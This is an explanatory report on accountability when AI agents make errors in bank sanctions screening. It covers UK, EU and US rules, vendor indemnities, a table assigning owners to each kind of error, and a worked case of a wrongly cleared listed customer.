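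British rules also leave responsibility with the firm, but the FCA's review of May 2026 found that firms often fail to oversee work they have delegated. The regulator has assessed sanctions controls at more than 150 firms since February 2022. Some relied heavily on their corporate group or a screening vendor and couldn't show that anyone at the firm checked the work. Firms or their vendors had left whole categories of names out of screening, and some firms couldn't show that senior managers had recently reviewed the decision to exclude them. Where third parties checked customers, it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for sanctions risk.

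One retail bank in the review had no effective backup when its outside screening system went down, and thousands of payments queued without screening. An agent that runs on a vendor's servers creates the same weakness, and it adds a dependence on the company that supplies the model.

Common root causes of the breaches that firms reported were weak due diligence, poor alert handling, faults in name and payment screening, and failures to keep assets frozen or follow the terms of a licence. Problems with screening and alert handling caused the most breaches. Banks are now giving these two tasks to agents, but the FCA did not test whether agents do them better or worse than people.

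Unclear responsibility may also help explain why firms took 116 days on average to report a possible breach in 2025. Most firms the FCA reviewed knew they had to report to OFSI, but many had no procedure for reporting to other authorities, such as the office that enforces trade sanctions. Their policies often didn't explain how staff should take a problem to senior management. Of the breaches reported in 2025, 35% involved activity from earlier years, down from 48% in 2024. In *UK Financial Conduct Authority review of firms sanctions systems and controls*, Firth reads the review as evidence that firms have made real improvements since 2022 but still have gaps that cause breaches.

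### Named people

Article 11 of the EU regulation requires a bank to name two people. One is a member of the management body who is responsible for the bank's compliance with the regulation. The other is a compliance officer, who runs the policies and controls day to day, including those for sanctions, and reports suspicions to the authorities. The bank has to protect the compliance officer from retaliation and commercial pressure, which matters if the officer wants to suspend an AI agent that saves the bank millions.

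Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and one senior manager must be responsible for the firm's defences against financial crime. Firms must certify every year that staff in certain other important roles are fit for them, and basic conduct rules cover most of the remaining staff.

A senior manager isn't automatically guilty when the firm breaks a rule. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator must show that the firm broke a requirement, and that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened and didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A manager who tested the agent, read the results and acted on them would have a good defence even if the agent later missed someone.

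Relying on a supplier's word is a poor defence. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier properly and got enough assurance that it was ready. The case didn't involve AI or sanctions, but an executive who accepts a vendor's accuracy figure without testing it would be in a similar position.

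People have disagreed for years about whether this regime is clear enough for AI. Respondents to a consultation summarised in the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) said that existing governance structures, including the regime, could handle AI risks. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance on how individual accountability applies to AI, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance then left the regime unchanged in July. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the regulator to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous systems.

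Separate reforms could change the regime. In *SMCR+ View* (2026), Simmons & Simmons expected a consultation in the second half of 2026 and hoped it would remove at least half of the administrative burden. A bank should be careful about what it cuts, because a statement of responsibilities that never mentions the agent will be of little use after an error.

### The FCA on AI

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and from firms' AI tests. It applies to tools that a firm builds, buys, or receives as part of another system, including those that only support staff decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). A bank therefore can't exclude an agent from the FCA document's scope by calling it an assistant.

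The publication creates no new rules. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, it says senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas, with expert help if needed. It also warns against treating human oversight as a box-ticking exercise. Some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When something went wrong, staff had no clear way to escalate it, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability.

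Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) concludes that the FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models each day and who is ultimately accountable for using them. For a sanctions agent, the head of screening might handle daily oversight, while the senior manager responsible for financial crime might be ultimately accountable. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reads the FCA's publication as confirming that firms can't outsource their responsibility to vendors or language models.

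Banks may also have to report errors that did no harm. The FCA expects incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Rusu (2026), in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, called such reporting for agents "a regulatory priority", quoted in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). A wrong clearance that a reviewer catches is a near-miss in the ordinary sense, but reporting each one would overwhelm the regulator. A sudden run of them after a model update seems much more likely to count as significant.

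The FCA isn't asking for new powers over AI for now, as its chief executive told the Treasury Committee in October. The FCA's examples aren't specific to sanctions, and they don't show how much checking would protect a senior manager whose AI agent misses a person on a sanctions list. The first enforcement cases will probably make that clearer.

### American supervisors and model risk

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the guidance under which American banks tested their models for the next 15 years. It called for sound development, independent validation and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the knowledge and standing to force changes. In 2021, supervisors explained how those principles applied to the systems banks use to comply with money-laundering and sanctions rules.

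The banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI out of the new version, saying both are new and changing quickly. In sanctions screening, the guidance may therefore cover a statistical model that scores name matches but not the agent that decides what to do with the alert. British banks have no such gap, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, which lists the UK's model-risk rules among those that already apply to AI.

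OFAC enforces sanctions separately from the banking agencies, so the omission doesn't reduce a US bank's liability, but it does leave the bank with less official advice on how to prevent a miss. Until that changes, it would be sensible to validate the agent as strictly as the 2011 guidance would have required, since an examiner can still criticise weak controls.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

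*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame an operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that chose it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They received much of the blame, although the panel had misled them.

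An analyst who confirms an agent's clearances may be in a similar position. If the screen shows only "The dates of birth differ" and the bank allows 40 seconds per case, the analyst has little chance of noticing Nadir's swapped date. The log will still record that a named employee approved the clearance.

In a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. Only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The figures cover all kinds of work and only the firms that took part, but they suggest that when an agent makes a mistake, an employee will usually have approved it.

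Blaming the reviewer can also leave the fault in place. If a bank dismisses the analyst who cleared Nadir, the agent will make the same mistake with the next swapped date, and a new analyst will probably approve it too. Other reviewers may hide their own mistakes, so the agent's owner will hear about fewer of them.

Reviewers should still answer for what they control. Before disciplining a reviewer, the bank can check whether the reviewer's screen showed the evidence, whether the workload left time to read it, and whether the reviewer had the authority to stop the case. If all three were true and the reviewer approved a hundred files without opening any, the reviewer is at fault. If any was false, the bank should look first at whoever designed the screen or set the target. The analysts at the wholesale bank broke procedure when they skipped mandatory escalation to meet internal targets, which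 a manager had set.

### When nobody is named

A bank can also divide responsibility among so many departments that nobody answers for an error. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* observes that accountability for AI systems, and the knowledge needed to understand them, usually lie in separate departments such as technology, operations, compliance and risk. When an agent misses a listed person, technology may correctly say that the model worked as specified, compliance that the policy was clear, and operations that it followed the recommendation.

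The FCA's review describes a case of this kind that didn't involve AI. A retail bank's software correctly raised alerts after the government sanctioned someone, but the bank released payments before it restricted the accounts. The regulator traced the failure to poor prioritisation, escalation and handoffs between teams, and to manual processes that broke down when fewer staff were on duty. Giving the alerts to a better agent wouldn't have prevented the failure, because the delay came after the alert.

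A committee can approve an agent, but one person should own it afterwards and have the authority to suspend it without waiting for the next meeting. Naming an owner isn't enough if someone else controls the budget, the vendor contract and the off switch. The bank would then only have shifted the blame from the analyst to a manager who also has little control over the agent. If the compliance officer has to answer for the agent, the technology department shouldn't be able to change its model without that officer's consent.

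### What a vendor's indemnity can shift

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses. Firms increasingly need to think about indemnities because third parties supply 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in the British survey and 53% of those they consider most important. Lewis Silkin lists the allocation of liability among the points that firms now negotiate in AI contracts.

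A vendor can agree to pay for an investigation, the rechecking of old alerts, and compensation to customers. But it can't take over the bank's duty to freeze assets or report a breach, and OFSI or OFAC will still pursue the bank. The vendor also can't take a senior manager's place in an enforcement case.

It's less certain that a bank can recover the penalty itself. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a supermarket recover a competition fine from the directors and employees it blamed, because the law had made the company itself responsible. A court might be more willing to allow recovery if a bank broke sanctions rules without being at fault, but a bank shouldn't rely on that. The FCA's rules also forbid firms to insure against FCA fines or to pay them for employees.

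Most software contracts also cap what the vendor has to pay. Suppose a bank pays £200,000 a year for its agent, and the cap is one year's fees. A miss leads to a £160,000 penalty, £400,000 of work rechecking old clearances, and £40,000 in compensation to customers whose accounts the bank froze by mistake during the recheck. The bank bears £400,000 of the £600,000 total, even if the vendor accepts all the blame. The result is the same if the law stops the bank from recovering the penalty, because the remaining £440,000 is still more than the cap.

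The bank might recover nothing. If the vendor promised in the contract that the agent would catch 98% of listed people, missing one in 50 doesn't breach it. The vendor may also point out that the bank chose the matching threshold, wrote the policy, or had a reviewer who approved the clearance. When the vendor has built its product on another company's model, as FIS has with Claude, the bank may have no contract with the model's developer.

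Other clauses may therefore be more useful to a bank than the indemnity. It can require notice before the vendor changes the model, access to the records of each decision, the right to test the system with planted cases, and help with an investigation at any hour. The FCA considers it good practice for contracts with screening vendors to set update frequencies, data standards and escalation routes. An agreed exit plan is also important, because a bank that can't replace its vendor is in a weak position to enforce anything. Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority of firms had tested their exit plans.

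### Who owns which error

The table lists a proposed owner for each kind of error. It isn't a legal standard, and a small firm may give several of these roles to one person. "Decides" covers what happens to the affected accounts and whether the system keeps running. The sanctions officer is the compliance officer who deals with the authorities. The bank is liable to the authority in every row, so the last column shows only who bears the financial loss.

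| Error | Who decides | Who repairs | Who reports | Who compensates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List not updated | Head of screening | Owner of the list data, with the vendor | Sanctions officer, if a listed person got through | Bank; vendor if it missed an agreed update |
| Name variant not matched | Head of screening | Owner of the matching software | Sanctions officer | Bank; vendor if it had promised to match such names |
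| Agent misread evidence | Agent's owner | Agent's owner, with the developer | Sanctions officer | Bank; vendor up to the cap |
| Policy unclear | Senior manager for financial crime | Author of the policy | Sanctions officer | Bank |
| Reviewer given too little time | Head of operations | Head of operations, by adding staff or cutting volume | Sanctions officer | Bank, never the reviewer |
| Wrongful freeze | Sanctions investigator | Owner of whichever step failed | Sanctions officer, who corrects any earlier report | Bank pays the customer, then claims from the vendor if it can |
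| Late report | Senior manager for financial crime | Sanctions officer | Sanctions officer, with the reason for the delay | Bank |

The senior manager decides what to do about a late report because the sanctions officer may have caused the delay. For the same reason, when a team makes an error, someone outside it should check the team's explanation of the cause.

An innocent customer whose account is wrongly frozen may have no right to damages in Britain. Section 44 of the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 protects a firm from civil claims over something it did in the reasonable belief that sanctions law required it. The customer can still complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. If an agent froze the account by itself, the bank might struggle to show that anyone there reasonably believed the law required the freeze, which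 is another reason to leave freezes to people.

### One error, followed through

Suppose a British bank has accepted Nadir as a customer. The bank uses a vendor's agent to propose which alerts to clear, and reviewers confirm the proposals. The vendor's contract requires 30 days' notice of any change to the model, but on 1 June the vendor changes the model without notice. On 10 June a payment of £2,400 raises an alert on Nadir. The agent writes that the dates of birth differ and proposes clearing the alert, and a reviewer with a target of 40 seconds per case agrees.

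On 3 July the agent clears a planted customer whose day and month of birth are swapped. The agent's owner suspends it that afternoon and orders a recheck of every clearance since 1 June. An investigator reaches Nadir's file on 6 July and obtains a birth certificate showing that he was born in Mosul on 5 March 1981. Nadir is the listed man, and £31,000 has passed through his account since he was wrongly cleared.

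The investigator freezes the account immediately. The sanctions officer sends OFSI a first report the same day, before the bank knows the full cause. The officer also tells the FCA, because the breach points to a weakness in the bank's controls. With the average delay the FCA found in 2025, the report would have gone out on 30 October.

The bank is liable for the breach. The vendor broke its promise to give notice, so the bank can claim some of the cost of the recheck. The vendor will probably argue that the bank's own reviewer approved the clearance. That dispute could take months, and the bank can't delay the freeze or the report until it is settled.

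The bank's policy already clearly told the agent not to treat a swapped date as a conflict. The agent's owner has to explain why the planted cases took a month to reveal the fault. None of the earlier cases had a swapped date, so the owner adds some and replaces the agent's date comparison with a fixed rule. The head of operations answers for the 40-second target and has to raise it before the agent goes back into use.

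The reviewer saw only the agent's summary and had no time to open the passport, so the bank has no good reason to discipline them. The senior manager for financial crime is at greater risk. If the manager had approved the target after reading that reviewers were missing planted errors, the FCA could argue that this wasn't a reasonable step. If the manager had asked for the figures on missed errors and acted on them, the bank would still have broken the law, but the manager might well not have.

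During the recheck, the bank also freezes the account of an innocent man with a similar name, and he misses his rent. The investigator lifts the freeze two days later, and the sanctions officer corrects the report to OFSI. The bank pays the man's late fee and compensates him for the trouble, whether or not section 44 would have protected it in court.
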